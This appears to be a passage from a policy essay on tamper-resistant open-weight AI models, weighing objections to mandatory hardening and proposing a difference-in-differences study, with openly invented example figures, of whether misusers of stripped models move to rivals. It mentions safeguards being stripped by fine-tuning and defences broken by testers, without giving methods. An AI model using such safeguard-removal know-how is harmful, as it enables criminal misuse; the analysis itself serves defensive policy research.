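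This objection is serious but not decisive. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe, although blocking a company's sales is much easier than blocking a download. Some Chinese developers also take precautions when they release models. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, and Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3.

Critics can also argue that no defence is ready to be made compulsory. Outside testers have broken most defences, so a law requiring them might make models less capable without protecting them from tampering. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards to do well in evaluations. People could then put too much trust in a certificate of tamper resistance, much as many doctors wrongly believed that abuse-deterrent pills were less addictive.

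Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and let firms keep private data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Costly requirements could leave open-weight development to a few rich companies.

These arguments are strong against a law that requires developers to harden their models now, but much weaker against a requirement to test the most capable models before release by fine-tuning them for harm and to publish a summary of the results. Testing doesn't make a model worse, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer a foreign one.

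### How to measure displacement

Alpert and colleagues compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. Researchers could adapt this method to study what happens when a developer makes the next version of a popular model harder to tamper with.

They should compare groups of users, not models. If a misuser leaves A's model for a competitor's, use of A's falls by one and use of the competitor's rises by one. A comparison between the two models would show a difference of two, although total misuse hadn't changed. Suitable groups might be criminal chatbot services, malicious applications on GitHub and communities on underground forums. The researchers would measure how much each group had relied on stripped versions of A's earlier models, then estimate

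Y_gt = α_g + γ_t + δ_t × A_g + λ_t × R_g + ε_gt

Y_gt is an outcome for group g in month t, such as the capability of the models it uses or the number of victims it is known to have harmed. A_g is the group's earlier reliance on A's models, and R_g is its reliance on close rivals. Including R_g addresses Zhang and Guth's objection that the original OxyContin studies left out generic pills. α_g, γ_t and ε_gt work as they did in Alpert and colleagues' equation, with groups in place of states. The main result is δ_t, the additional change in groups that relied more on A. It should be close to zero before the hardened release. If it isn't, the groups were already diverging for some other reason.

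The old weights would still work, so the researchers couldn't expect use of A's old models to collapse as use of the old OxyContin did. They would have to estimate how many groups would have upgraded to A's new version if A had not hardened it. The invented figures below show what happened over the following year to 100 applications that relied on A and 100 similar applications that relied on a developer that didn't harden its new version.

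| What the application did | Relied on A | Relied on the other developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded to a stripped copy of the new version | 5 | 65 | −60 |
| Kept the old version | 40 | 15 | +25 |
| Moved to a rival's model | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Disappeared from view | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Hardening prevented 60 applications from upgrading. Of these, 25 kept a weaker model and 25 moved to a rival. The other ten may have shut down or moved to a rival's model in private, so displacement to rivals was between 42% (25/60) and 58% (35/60). If the researchers had ignored the applications that disappeared, they would have reported only the lower figure.

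A's new version might also be unpopular because it is slow or expensive. The researchers could check this by looking at harmless applications that had never used a stripped copy. If these left A at the same rate, the hardening of refusals was probably not the reason. If a second developer hardened its models, that would provide another test, as the change to Opana ER did for Graham and colleagues.

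The sample could be too small. 10a Labs found roughly 400 explicitly malicious applications, and only some of those would have relied on any one developer. Data on victims would be even harder to find, because a victim rarely knows which model a criminal used.

A laboratory experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers a hardened model or an ordinary one, let them use any other tools, and give them a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. If both groups did equally well in the same time, the safeguard would not have made misuse harder or slower. The experiment couldn't show how many real misusers would make the effort, since volunteers do what the researchers ask.
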